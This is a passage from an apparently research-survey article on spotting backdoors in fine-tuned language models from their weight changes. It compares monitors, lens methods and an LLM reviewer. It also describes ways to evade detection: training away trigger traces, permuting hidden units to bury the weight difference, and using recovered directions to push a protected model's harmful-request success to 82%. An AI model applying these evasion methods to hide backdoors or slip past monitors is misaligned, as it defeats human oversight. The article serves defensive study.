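| Hazardous biology and hacking knowledge removed | 36% | 0.7% |
| Harmful content suppressed | 95% | 0.9% |

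A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a small matrix product that fine-tuning adds to a weight matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the backdoor results as 93% to 100%, but that range leaves out the adapter with multiple triggers, which had a lower rate. They think the rate was low because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. However, when they repeated the test with unusual trigger words, the rate was still only 70%.

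Having separate directions helped. A simpler monitor measured only how much the activations of the two models differed in size. On one model trained with poisoned feedback, it caught 11.5% of triggered prompts, while WeightWatch caught all of them. Safety training had changed the activations too, and a single number couldn't distinguish that change from the effect of the poisoning. Subtracting the original weights also helped. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, detection was perfect for two of the five models with poisoned feedback, but for another it fell to 7%, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%.

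Although the directions come from the weights alone, the monitor needs ordinary traffic as a baseline. It can catch a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. An alarm means an activation was unusual along a direction that fine-tuning changed, and someone still has to find out why. The directions can also help an attacker. Zhong and Raghunathan removed them from the activations and added a short prefix to the prompt, which raised the success rate of harmful requests to one protected model from 9.6% to 82%.

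### Hiding from the weights

It would be better to find a backdoor before anyone triggers it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated the singular vectors of ΔW into words and compared this with methods that run both models on ordinary text. In one test, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a secret string. In a second version, they also penalised the model for giving whale words any noticeable probability without the trigger. The table shows where each method ranked its highest-placed whale-related word among about 72,600 words.

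| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Penalised backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, translated directly | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, translated with a refined lens | 1 | 1 |
| Activations, translated directly | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 |

The refined lens is a matrix that estimates how a direction in one layer affects the last layer. Fitting it requires some text and test questions, but it only has to be fitted once for each original model. In 11 of 12 settings, reading the weights through this lens put a relevant word in the top ten.

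Weight comparisons have their own blind spots. They miss a backdoor if fine-tuning changes only the matrices that read from the residual stream. An attacker can also reorder a layer's hidden units. Suppose the original output matrix is [1 0; 0 1] and the attacker swaps its two columns, along with the corresponding rows of the matrices before it. The network computes the same function, but the difference is now

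[0 1; 1 0] − [1 0; 0 1] = [−1 1; 1 −1]

with a singular value of 2 that has nothing to do with training. In a large layer, such differences can bury the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge this weakness, but point out that the unusually large weight change would itself be noticeable.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. For a backdoor that turned off refusals, refusal words ranked as high in the low-rank adapter's control as in the backdoored model. So the weights showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could turn them off.

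Some methods ignore the directions. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses statistics such as how strongly the largest singular values dominate, and cleanly separates poisoned adapters from harmless ones in three language models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) perfectly separates its own set of adapters using the overall size of the weight change. That size is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, but we can calculate it from the matrix entries without decomposition. Controls like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would help show whether these methods detect backdoors or just unusual training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) mentions an earlier finding that models with spare capacity may hide poisoning well enough to defeat weight analysis.

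### Is the change a problem?

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could make this judgement from a one-page summary of ΔW. The backdoor made a small coding model send web requests to an address ending in "invalid" instead of "test". The summary listed words associated with the top 16 singular vectors of each matrix's change. But in three models that Bulut examined during development, these vectors typically accounted for only 15–19% of the squared size of the change in an MLP output matrix. Bulut therefore added a second table, made by applying the whole change in the last MLP layer to individual tokens.

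The reviewing model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it correctly described the change in all 40. But it found none of 48 backdoored low-rank adapters, and the summary can't show the trigger. When the reviewer instead saw how the models' predictions differed on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Running the model was the better check here. However, Bulut didn't test attackers who try to hide their changes, and the whale experiment shows that such attackers can train away the traces this check relies on.

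The reviewer also received a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. When the description allowed the new address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models, although the weights and the summary were the same as before. They could show that fine-tuning had made "invalid" more likely in place of "test", but not whether anyone had asked for that change.
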